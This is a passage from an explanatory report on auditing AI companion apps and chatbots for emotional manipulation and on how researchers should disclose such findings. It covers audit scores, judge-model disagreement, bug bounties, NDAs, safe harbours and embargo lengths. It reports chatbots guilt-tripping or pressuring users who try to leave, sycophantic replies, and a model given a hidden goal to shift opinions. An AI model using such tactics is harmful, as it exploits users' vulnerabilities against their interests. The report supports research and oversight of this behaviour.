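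A fair comparison breaks down each app's score by tactic, as De Freitas and colleagues did in an appendix, because a company is entitled to know how much of its score comes from the mildest tactic. In their study, this was a reply like "You're leaving already?" People could disagree about whether that is manipulation, since a friend might say the same at the end of an evening. If the researchers had not counted it, the average across the five apps that used any tactic would have fallen from 37% to around 26%. They had a good reason to count it, because a line of this kind kept people talking longer in their experiment.

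The table adds 95% intervals, which follow from the number of replies.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | 95% interval | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | 52–66% | Popular characters, chosen at random |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | 50–64% | Popular characters, chosen at random |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | 25–37% | A new profile for each conversation |
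| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | 20–33% | Popular characters, chosen at random |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9–18% | Programming interface |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0–2% | Programming interface |

PolyBuzz has the highest score, but it is only 2 points above Talkie, and the margin of error for the difference is almost 10 points, so the two can't be ranked. Replika and Character.AI are also too close to rank. The gaps between Talkie and Replika and between Character.AI and Chai are larger than chance would explain. Flourish scored zero, so its true rate under these conditions is probably under 2%, far below PolyBuzz's 59%.

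The audit included Flourish as a contrast. It is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose as well as profit, and De Freitas and colleagues predicted that it would not use these tactics. Including it was a good decision, because a test that finds these tactics in every product may be too sensitive. But the people who made that prediction also coded the replies, so it could have influenced their coding. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they could have made the same errors if they shared the same expectation. Using raters who can't see which app wrote a reply would easily remove that risk.

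The last column shows a more serious problem. The two apps with the lowest scores, Chai and Flourish, are the only two that the researchers reached through a programming interface, which let them automate the conversations. A company may serve different characters or instructions through that interface than in its app. Nothing suggests that this happened with Chai or Flourish, and Flourish's purpose is a good explanation for its score. But the audit can't show whether the access method affected the results. Twenty manual conversations in each of the two apps would have been a useful check.

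The results for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI also depend on which characters were popular at the time. If users write many of a platform's characters, the collection keeps changing, and the platform's score could shift in a month without any decision by the company.

### From 43% to 37%

The first version of the audit put the overall share of manipulative farewells at 43%, and a later version put it at 37%. An Indian news report, Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged*, still gives 43%, while Harvard Gazette gives "more than 37 percent".

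The later figure can be reproduced from the table, where the counts add up to 374 manipulative replies. That is 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish, but 31.2% of all 1,200 replies. The later version's abstract reports 37% in the same sentence as 1,200 farewells, which is the wrong total for that figure.

It is less clear where the 43% came from. Leaving out both Chai and Flourish gives 347 out of 800, or 43.4%, so the first headline may have covered only the four remaining apps. The match could also be a coincidence, and an error in an early draft or a change in the coding would explain the drop just as well. A dated note of one or two sentences on what changed, and whether it affected any app's own score, is enough to prevent this guesswork. The note matters most to the companies, because a journalist who finds the older version will keep printing the higher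 number.

The press also introduced errors. In *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, written for the news site Futurism, Tangermann correctly reports that five of the six apps used the tactics. But a caption in the article gives the figure as "almost half of the most popular AI companion apps", which mistakes a share of farewells for a share of apps and understates how many companies used the tactics. Tangermann also describes the material as "real farewells" from real-world conversations, when GPT-4o played the user in chats with the real apps. That error is hardly the journalist's fault, since the researchers' own abstract uses the words "real farewells".

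A score of 59% for PolyBuzz doesn't mean that 59% of its sessions end with manipulation, because only some users say an explicit goodbye when they leave. According to Harvard Gazette, the proportion is between 11% and 20%, depending on the data set, though it is much higher after long conversations. The article quotes De Freitas and none of the six companies, so its readers can't tell whether any of them disputes its score. A company's reply may be worthless public relations, or it may point out that the researchers tested an old version, and readers can judge that only if the reply appears with the score.

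### Reporting rules, and how studies from 2026 compare

A named finding should specify the product and version, the dates, the access route, and settings such as temperature, language and subscription level, so that someone else can repeat the test. Rauh and colleagues do this well for apps. They began with a list of more than 130, narrowed it to those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character, and took the five with the most users. They installed each app on a factory-reset Google Pixel 6a running Android 16 and followed a script through registration, free use and a paid subscription. A company that thinks they singled it out can check the selection rule, and one that disputes a finding can follow the same steps on the same kind of phone.

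The best recent example for language models also gives reason for caution about judges. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI encourage a user's growing emotional attachment. Claude Sonnet 4 played four invented users, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Depending on the conversation, the user came to treat the chatbot as a person, as a loved one, as a replacement for human contact, or as all three. In the control conversations, the user did none of these. Each combination of model, user and behaviour was run five times, producing 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges each.

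Singh and colleagues recorded the dated version of every model and published the transcripts. They also pre-registered the study, meaning they fixed their main comparisons and scoring rules before collecting the data. Pre-registration protects the named companies, because researchers who choose their measure afterwards can nearly always find one that makes a particular product look bad.

Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply. They ranked the 800 conversations in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Singh and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each tested model, and it averaged only 0.47. The tested models differed so much that either judge could tell an effusive one from a reserved one, but the judges often disagreed about which conversations with a given model had gone worse.

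The two judges led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the study's 24 planned comparisons between escalating conversations and the controls. In 7 of those 10, one judge's scores indicated that escalation made a model's behaviour worse, while the other's indicated that it made it better. A team using only one judge would have published its results with ordinary error margins, unaware that the other judge gave different results. Singh and colleagues therefore present the order of the models, which was the same under both judges, as their robust result and treat the size of each effect as dependent on the judge. A named comparison should report disagreement between judges as well as sampling error, because the disagreement may well be the larger source of uncertainty.

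The study has weaknesses too. Both judges again come from companies whose models are in the test, and the version of Claude that judged the replies had also played the user, so any blind spot in that model could affect both the conversations and the scores. Two of the seven signals that the judges scored fell slightly below the study's own reliability cut-off of 0.5. The researchers kept them because they had settled the list after a pilot. The companies could still object to a score built partly on those signals, but the paper discloses the problem.

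Singh and colleagues are more careful about causes than Kran and colleagues were. Both teams found that models from the same company behave alike. Kran and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a developer's values and "safety mindset". Singh and colleagues write that it "suggests" a role for choices such as post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on two models per company, but engineers could test it, and it does not imply that anyone has bad character.

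A report can also compare products without discussing causes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) covers about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, and estimates how likely each is to respond in a particular way when a user is vulnerable. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and stayed present, and Character.AI divided its replies among several strategies. A company could check these descriptions against its own logs. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 came to ask distressed users fewer follow-up questions and to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere more often. DarkBench could not have detected this change because it uses one answer per prompt.

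Comparing products using real conversations can also be unfair because people choose their chatbots. If lonelier people prefer Replika, some of the difference between Replika and GPT-4.1 may come from the users. The study accounts for the user's state at each moment, but its exploratory comparisons suggest that replies also vary with users' existing psychological risks and their bond with the companion. Testing every product with the same simulated users avoids this problem but is less realistic.

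Researchers should disclose who paid for the work and any connection to a company in the comparison. Kran and colleagues name their sponsors, Apart Research and the Long-Term Future Fund. Free access to a model, a consulting contract or shares would matter as much as a grant, particularly when one product gets a perfect score that its maker can advertise. Researchers should name the judge model in the same statement, because one company's product is then being used to grade its competitors.

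Old results need dates wherever they appear. A summary of the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, written for a Harvard webinar in April 2026, uses the present tense: over a third of farewell responses "contain emotionally manipulative tactics". The study had appeared the year before, and any of the six apps could have changed since. The past tense and a date would have made the sentence accurate. Anyone who wants to describe current behaviour has to run the test again, with the original prompts to measure change and some new ones in case a company has tuned its product to the old set.

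Singh and colleagues have made it fairly easy to repeat their study with newer models. Their code reads the list of models from a configuration file, so another team can add a new release and run the same conversations. They chose their eight models in April 2026 from those that consumers could use for free, and published in November. A company that has replaced its model in the meantime can fairly ask for a new test before anyone applies the old score to its current product.

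## Should the company be told first, and how long should researchers wait?

A company told about a finding before publication can point out mistakes in it and may be able to fix the behaviour. It can also stall or involve its lawyers. Security researchers accept those risks because publishing too early would help attackers. Researchers who study manipulation often have a weaker reason to wait, and they may not know where to send a report.

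### A proposal for reporting AI flaws

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers who find a flaw don't report it to anyone. Others tell only one developer, although models from other companies often have the same flaw.

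The co-authors want researchers to fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies that the behaviour violates. If the flaw is in what a model writes, the researcher should also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. That requirement suits manipulation well, but the policy field is harder to complete. A companion app may have no published rule on how its characters should treat someone who wants to leave, so the researcher would have to argue from an implied one, such as an advertisement's promise that the companion cares about its user.

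Companies would run a proper disclosure programme, not just provide an email address. Outsiders could report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced the problem and worked on it. The programme would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security holes. It would also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke the company's rules.

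Longpre and his co-authors also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected, including model developers, app developers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the embargo and handle requests for more time. A neutral body would be useful because a researcher and a company can disagree indefinitely about how long an embargo should last. But the proposal assumes that a company which receives a good report will want to act on it. That assumption is much safer for a leak of customer data than for a farewell message that keeps customers in the app.

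### What FLARE-AI does so far

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system introduced in 2026, puts part of the proposal into practice. A reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the system stops the normal process and gives the reporter guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing such material as evidence may be illegal.

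The reporter then describes the system and the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the location, and that most existing forms collect little more than the model's name. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients and lets the reporter choose among them. It doesn't store the report centrally, so someone who only wants a well-organised document can download the report without sending it to anyone.

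The guilt-laden farewell fits this form awkwardly. People could disagree about whether it has "already caused harm". The question about bad intent makes most sense for an outside attacker, and a reporter who suspects the company's own product team would have to explain that in the description. Researchers can still report the farewell this way, because the form covers every flaw and hazard, while most company programmes cover fewer.

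The system was mainly meant to route reports to the right recipients, but the demonstration version could not yet do much of this. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the release in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from the system. For other organisations, the reporter got a list of suitable recipients and a file to send them. Longpre and colleagues had tried early prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found before. Later research will need to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

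Researchers can already send reports to CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. Its experts review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also list a flaw in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, though they may well decide that a chatbot's guilt trip does not belong there. The 49 experts who advised on FLARE-AI included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but nobody from a specialist companion-app company.

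While designing the system, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI problems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allow anonymous reports, which could deter a user who is embarrassed about a relationship with a chatbot or a researcher whose visa depends on a government's goodwill. Eight coordinate with other organisations. Nine allow public disclosure, but that count includes Anthropic's security programme, which asks researchers to reveal nothing, not even that a vulnerability exists, until Anthropic has confirmed in writing that they may.

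### Is manipulation in scope anywhere?

In the largest survey of company policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. For those 48, they recorded which problems each policy accepted or excluded.

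| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in the model's input | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Harmful output is the category closest to manipulation, and companies that mention it are about evenly split on whether to accept reports of it. Most companies don't mention it, so only 5% of all 264 accept reports about content safety. Content safety problems, such as toxic content and misinformation, made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample. The mismatch is large even allowing for news coverage, which, as the researchers concede, probably inflates the 41% because journalists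 notice an offensive chatbot more readily than a quietly repaired security hole.

The sample came from product lists that the research firm Gartner compiles for corporate buyers, so it probably contains few companion apps. The companies' reasons for excluding these problems would apply to companions too. Eight said that such reports don't demonstrate enough impact, and seven that the model was behaving as expected. Others objected that testers can't reproduce the problem consistently, or that engineers can't patch it directly. "Behaving as expected" is a reasonable answer to a complaint that a chatbot is rude, but a company that said it about a farewell message that keeps people in an app against their wishes would come close to admitting that the manipulation was intended.

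None of the three largest American developers lists manipulation by its own chatbot among the findings it will pay for. OpenAI (2026) came nearest in March, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall outside conventional security. The listed categories cover hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and evasion of account controls. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report on the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 would have had a good claim under that clause, because OpenAI could restore the previous version, but a report on a tendency spread through a model's training would have a poor one.

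Security rules can be a poor fit for manipulative behaviour. OpenAI's programme requires that the hijacking of an agent be reproducible at least half the time. In the goodbye study, Replika and Character.AI each answered roughly three farewells in ten manipulatively. Users would not consider that rare, but it would fall short of a similar threshold.

Anthropic excludes everything about model content and responses from its public bounty and directs safety concerns to a separate mailbox. Its page on voluntary commitments gives users a different mailbox for what sounds like the same thing. Google's AI reward programme excludes jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though the company encourages people to report them by other means. These are a thumbs-down button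 with a choice of labels and a form for unlawful content. People who use the button get no acknowledgement.

Incident databases accept reports more readily. Three of those in the FLARE-AI survey, including the AI Incident Database, accept hazards as well as incidents, so researchers could report manipulative farewells before anyone has shown harm to a particular user. An entry creates a dated public record, but nobody at the company has to read it, so the researcher still needs to write to the company directly. If the app runs on another firm's model, the researcher should normally tell the app's provider first, since it controls the system prompt and the characters. The model's developer also needs to know if the behaviour appears without that prompt and those characters.

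### Confidentiality agreements and self-grading

Some programmes accept reports only from people who have agreed to keep them confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise this practice in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article about jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for such findings through programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may not reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications.

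Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy has a purpose until the company has fixed the problem. They object that the confidentiality agreements researchers sign have no end date and that nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed anything. A researcher who has signed one may also be barred from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, or from telling a government.

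Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that the company that built the model decides how serious a finding is, often under an unpublished rubric, and has a reason to mark severity down because it likes to advertise that its safeguards held. Anthropic confirms that it awards bounties on an internal rubric and at its own discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a published rubric and an appeal to an independent expert. Disputes about manipulation would be worse, because experts can agree on whether instructions for a weapon would work, but whether "You're leaving already?" counts as a serious flaw is a matter of opinion. The company would also be judging behaviour that earns it money.

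Both writers have first-hand knowledge of the matter and a stake in it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to the address that Elon Musk's AI company gives for safety issues and received only an automated response. The two writers suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but they cite no case in which it explains a company's silence, and an overworked safety team might also leave reports unanswered.

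Companies can have better reasons for confidentiality than the reputation management that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise. A published jailbreak can do damage within hours, and participants sometimes want secrecy themselves. When Anthropic gave partner companies access to its Mythos model to look for security holes, the partners asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Anthropic later relaxed the terms so that partners could inform regulators, other companies, the media and the public, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

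Confidentiality can be partial or temporary. Anthropic runs a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of one of its models that requires no NDA and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar terms more generally. Their confidentiality agreement would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could outline their work once the problem was fixed or a set period had passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers.

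A researcher with evidence of manipulation in ordinary use should not sign an open-ended NDA to get the company to listen, since the secrecy would not keep anything from an attacker. If a company offers internal data or a meeting with its engineers in exchange for silence, the researcher can ask for an end date, the freedom to publish the general finding and an exception for regulators. It is also sensible not to submit the finding to a confidential bounty programme until those terms are settled, since the programme's agreement may cover any submission.

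### Safe harbours and account bans

Most safe harbours protect researchers from lawsuits but not from losing their accounts. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

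The main development since then is a standard text from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. HackerOne (2026) launched it in January as a voluntary option for its customers. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report researchers for good-faith testing, and to lift "on a limited basis" the restrictions in its terms of service that would interfere. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. The text covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include work on manipulation.

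HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects research that the researcher has reported to the company while the company's programme is active, so someone who publishes first or never reports may have no protection. The statement also contains no express promise to leave accounts open. Its exemption from the terms of service for research ought to remove the usual ground for a ban, but a company could argue that the word "limited" makes the exemption too narrow to do so.

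HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the text. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. A researcher can check for the banner in a minute and should save a dated copy. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so an app's developer can't authorise tests of a model belonging to another firm.

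In its own safe harbour policy, dated May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. That gives the company more discretion than Longpre and his co-authors wanted, since they would have required evidence of a violation. The policy doesn't mention account bans. The rules fit manipulation research badly, though they suit security work. Testers must have the sole purpose of finding and reporting a vulnerability, and must not "retain any data that you collect", but a study of what chatbots say has to keep the conversations. Model responses are also outside the programme, so a researcher who relies on its safe harbour to study Claude's conversation would be taking a risk, and should ask for written permission.

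Public authorities offer less legal protection than researchers may expect. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Even where it does, researchers could still face a civil claim or a ban.

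A company can ban a researcher the same day, without going to court. A ban can cut off access to old conversations as well as new ones, so before first contacting the company privately, the team should save its transcripts, with dates and version details, somewhere the company can't reach. Guidance on HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research advises testers to clarify borderline conduct before they engage in it. A cautious company may say no, but asking is still worthwhile when a ban would end the project, for instance if the study depends on months of memory that an AI companion has built up in one account.

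### An embargo or a right of reply?

People often confuse two reasons for contacting a company early. An embargo gives the company time to fix a problem before the public learns of it. A right of reply gives it a few days to correct factual errors and comment, and publication goes ahead whether or not anything has changed. Journalists routinely offer a right of reply. When CyberScoop reported on HackerOne's safe harbour, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and said in the article that it had received none by the time of publication.

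Researchers should nearly always offer a company the right of reply before naming it. There is no standard deadline, but five to ten working days would usually give the company time to find the right engineer and check a test. The message should give the product, version, dates, method, score and a few of the model's replies, and ask whether any of this is wrong. It needn't include the whole draft. It should state the publication date as a plan and attach no conditions, because Anthropic, for one, withdraws its legal protection from anyone whose disclosure involves "extortion or threats". A sentence such as "we will publish unless you change this" could lead to that accusation.

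For embargoes there are established periods, though security teams designed them for software.

| Policy | Normal wait | Important exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Earlier or later in special cases, such as active exploitation |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a fix made in time | Names the company and product within about a week |
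| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in other people's software (from January 2027) | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for the rest | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw |

The CERT/CC terms come from its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and Willis (2025) announced its early naming as a trial. The figures in the last row come from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Until the end of 2026, Anthropic gives companies 90 days. It will normally go to an outside coordinator if a company hasn't answered within 15 days, and it publishes when the 90 days run out. These rules are sensible, but they are stricter than the ones Anthropic sets for itself, because its policy for people who report flaws in its own systems gives no date after which they may publish without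 its confirmation.

### A failure that someone can trigger

An embargo is easiest to justify when a chatbot behaves well in ordinary use but a particular input makes it deceive or pressure people. If the company can fix the failure, 30 to 45 days is a reasonable starting point. The 30 extra days that Project Zero allows for installing a fix are mostly unnecessary, because a chatbot usually runs on the company's own servers and a change there reaches every user at once. The extra days would make sense for a model that people download, since old copies stay in use.

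A company that needs to retrain a model may ask for more time. Anthropic's practice when it finds flaws is a good guide. It may grant 14 more days to a company that is making progress, which gives the company an incentive to show progress. If several providers use the same model, researchers should tell them all on the same day and should not automatically apply the longest reasonable extension request to everyone.

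The researcher should repeat the test with enough conversations before reporting that a fix worked. If the behaviour appeared in 5% of conversations, the probability of 20 clean conversations in a row would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even if the company had changed nothing. It takes about 60 clean conversations to bring that probability below 5%. If the embargo ends without a fix, the researcher can still publish the finding and name the product while withholding the prompt that triggers the behaviour.

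### A tactic that makes money

The case for an embargo is much weaker if a companion app uses guilt or curiosity to keep people talking, because the company would keep earning revenue from the tactic during the 45-day wait. A right of reply is enough, and the researcher should refuse an extension unless the company identifies a specific error that needs checking.

Researchers can tell the company as soon as the result has passed their own checks, while the paper goes through review on its normal schedule. Some companies don't know what their characters say at the end of a chat, so an early private warning might help users sooner than a paper that spends half a year in review. This isn't an embargo, because nobody has promised to delay anything. If the company fixes the app in the meantime, the researchers can report the original score with its date and add the result of a new test.

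Early notice gives a company time to prepare a campaign against the study, or to remove the tactic for a month and call the findings obsolete. Researchers can rebut that claim fairly well with saved transcripts. The risk of a campaign is a real drawback, and a team with good reason to expect one, perhaps because the company has attacked critics before, can limit the notice to the five days needed for a reply.

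In Project Zero's trial, Willis separates the name of a product from the technical details, so the public learns within about a week which company has a problem and when the deadline expires. A researcher who finds a retention tactic could likewise name the app and describe the behaviour in general terms, while withholding anything that would help a competitor copy it. However, an announcement without evidence would be unfair to the company. Software engineers understand that every large program has vulnerabilities, but readers who see "manipulation found in app X" with no rate and no method will assume the worst, so the notice should include at least the score and the number of conversations.

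### People in danger now

Some findings are too urgent for either schedule. An AI companion may threaten suicide when a user tries to leave, as in one of Chen and Hiniker's interviews, or a chatbot may encourage somebody's eating disorder, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did. The 7 days that Anthropic allows for flaws that attackers are already exploiting would be a sensible upper limit for these findings too.

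Researchers should tell the company the same day they find the behaviour, through every available channel, because it can act faster than anyone else. If the behaviour comes from one character that a user created, the platform could take it down within hours, and researchers can reasonably give it a day or two before going public. If the behaviour occurs across the app, they should warn the public within the week, even if the company is working on a fix. In that case, a day is long enough to wait for a reply. If the conversations show a real person at immediate risk, researchers should contact the emergency services or the study's safety contact before carrying out any disclosure plan.

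Publishing quickly raises the chance of a mistake. It may be right to publish a warning based on four conversations, but the researchers have to state that number, and someone outside the team should try to reproduce the behaviour first. The warning can be short, covering the product, what it does, who seems to be at risk and how often the researchers saw the behaviour. A ranking against other apps can wait until the sample is large enough.

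### When to tell a regulator

Danger to users, particularly children, is the clearest reason to go to a regulator without waiting for the company's answer. A regulator may be able to demand internal records that the company would never give a university. An apparent breach of a specific law is another reason. Once the Washington and Oregon laws on chatbots and young users take effect in January, a researcher who finds an apparent breach of either should send the evidence to that state's authorities at the same time as writing to the company.

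A profitable tactic aimed at adults is less urgent, and its legal status is less certain. Telling the regulator at the same time as the company, or a few days before publication, lets officials prepare for questions without giving them a veto. If the company is fixing a failure, researchers usually don't need to involve a regulator during the embargo unless people are at risk. That changes if the company stays silent (Anthropic's 15 days is a usable limit) or keeps asking for extensions without showing any work.

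Another reason for researchers to read an NDA closely before signing it is that it may limit their freedom to report to a regulator. They should also ask how the regulator will treat the material, because public-records laws may oblige it to release documents and end an embargo early. FLARE-AI can help to organise the evidence, but Longpre and colleagues did not build it to file complaints with regulators. Some of the organisations that receive its reports pass them on to the relevant authorities, but a researcher who wants to be sure that a regulator has seen the evidence has to send it directly.

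## How much of the prompts and methods should be published?

Researchers who publish a finding also have to decide how much of their prompts and methods to include. People who want to check the result will ask for the full details, and so will people who want to copy the behaviour. Those likely to copy it are outsiders who instruct a model to manipulate, and product teams looking for ways to keep users.

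Outsiders, such as fraudsters and propagandists, usually reach a model through an ordinary account. They need instructions that work and a model that will follow them. Product teams write the system prompt and may tune the model too, so they have little trouble getting it to follow instructions. They would rather know which tactic keeps people using the product longest and how many will complain. A provider can train its model to refuse an outsider's request, but that doesn't stop a company that wants the behaviour in its own product.

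"Prompt" can mean two things in this research. A test prompt is what a pretend user types to see how the chatbot responds, such as a request to compare two brands, and publishing it helps others detect manipulation. A steering prompt is a standing instruction that tells the model to influence people, so publishing it helps others produce manipulation. A single rule for both will either give away steering instructions or hide harmless test questions.

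### When true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he lists apply here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a virus or, in this field, a steering prompt that works. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a goodbye is a good moment to pressure someone might be one.

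Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which arises when publicity draws attention to something that was already available. This is a good answer to researchers who argue that their paper contains nothing new. Manipulative farewells were scattered across many private chats before anyone studied them. A paper that collects them, sorts them and measures their effects saves an imitator from having to do that work.

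In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing AI research gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would defend against misuse. They say the answer depends partly on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can understand and apply it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and whether they can spread it. Defenders can usually meet these last conditions for software because engineers can write and distribute a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research, which may expose weaknesses in people and institutions that nobody can patch.

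Manipulation research exposes weaknesses in both AI models and people. A finding about one model's weakness becomes less dangerous once the provider fixes it, by retraining or a new system prompt, or retires the model. But many people will go on finding it rude to leave a question unanswered, whichever product they use. Researchers should be more careful with findings about what works on people, because imitators can use them for much longer.

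### A benchmark with everything on show

Kran and colleagues put all 660 DarkBench test prompts on a public website, released their code and printed the definitions their judge models applied. In their ethics statement, they warn that malicious actors could use the benchmark to fine-tune models (train them further) to show more dark patterns, but they describe no safeguard against this.

The risk is real but small. The prompts are mostly things users might type anyway, such as a question asking whether the chatbot considers itself empathetic, or a request to correct the grammar of a sentence about newspapers. Someone training a model to use dark patterns would also need many answers labelled as showing those patterns. The release makes that easier by supplying the questions and a way to label the answers. Still, anyone able to fine-tune a model could have a language model write similar questions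 in an afternoon.

The DarkBench paper also proposes using the benchmark defensively, by fine-tuning models on it to remove the dark patterns. That could help users, but it would ruin DarkBench as a test of those models. A model trained on the 660 prompts would do well on them even if it still manipulated people in other kinds of conversation. Publishing the prompts is more likely to lead to good scores that mean little than to new manipulative models.

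### The farewell experiments and their two audiences

The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are a harder case because they measured what works on people. In the main experiment, all five manipulative farewells kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye, though by very different amounts. Guilt explained none of the effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which suggests that some people sent a quick complaint and left.

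Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether manipulation needs a long conversation first. The tactic that had worked best was about as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

The last experiment measured the backlash, using a farewell from an invented app called Companiona. The subtle tactic that held people longest caused no measurable backlash, but when asked, people rated it and the other four tactics as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A regulator could therefore probably detect this tactic with a survey, even though complaints would not reveal it.

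De Freitas and colleagues wrote for both marketers and regulators. They describe manipulative farewells as "a novel design lever that can boost engagement metrics", warn companies about the risks, and ask lawyers and regulators when emotional influence becomes compulsion. They published the wording of each farewell and its measured effects, and put their materials, data and code online. Withholding the transcripts protects the participants but does little to protect future users, because a product team already has plenty of transcripts and would learn more from the table of results.

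At least one company has used the results in advice to businesses. msg global, which employs one of the study's authors, published the blog post *When saying goodbye isn't enough* in 2025. It mostly warns businesses that manipulative farewells can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and it points them to the EU's AI Act. But its section on responsible design also advises them to favour "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over coercive or guilt-inducing ones.

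In the experiments, curiosity was one of the things that kept people talking after they had said goodbye. A generous reader could take the post's advice to mean that chatbots should be interesting, but the post never suggests letting people leave. Within weeks of the paper's release, the post had turned a finding about tactics that escape blame into something close to a recommendation. It also wrongly says that manipulated users sent 14 times more words. The paper gives that figure for messages and about six times for words.

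One blog post is weak evidence of misuse. No companion app is known to have changed its farewells because of the study, though a company that had done so would be unlikely to announce it. Large apps may not need the study. The researchers took the farewells they studied from apps that already used them, and an app with a million daily users could compare six farewells on a larger sample within an hour.

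The backlash results are probably more useful to such a company. Without a published study, it would have to wait months to see which users left, or run an internal survey about whether customers felt manipulated, which could later turn up in a lawsuit.

### Ten thousand people and a hidden goal

In a much larger study from Google's AI laboratory, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction.

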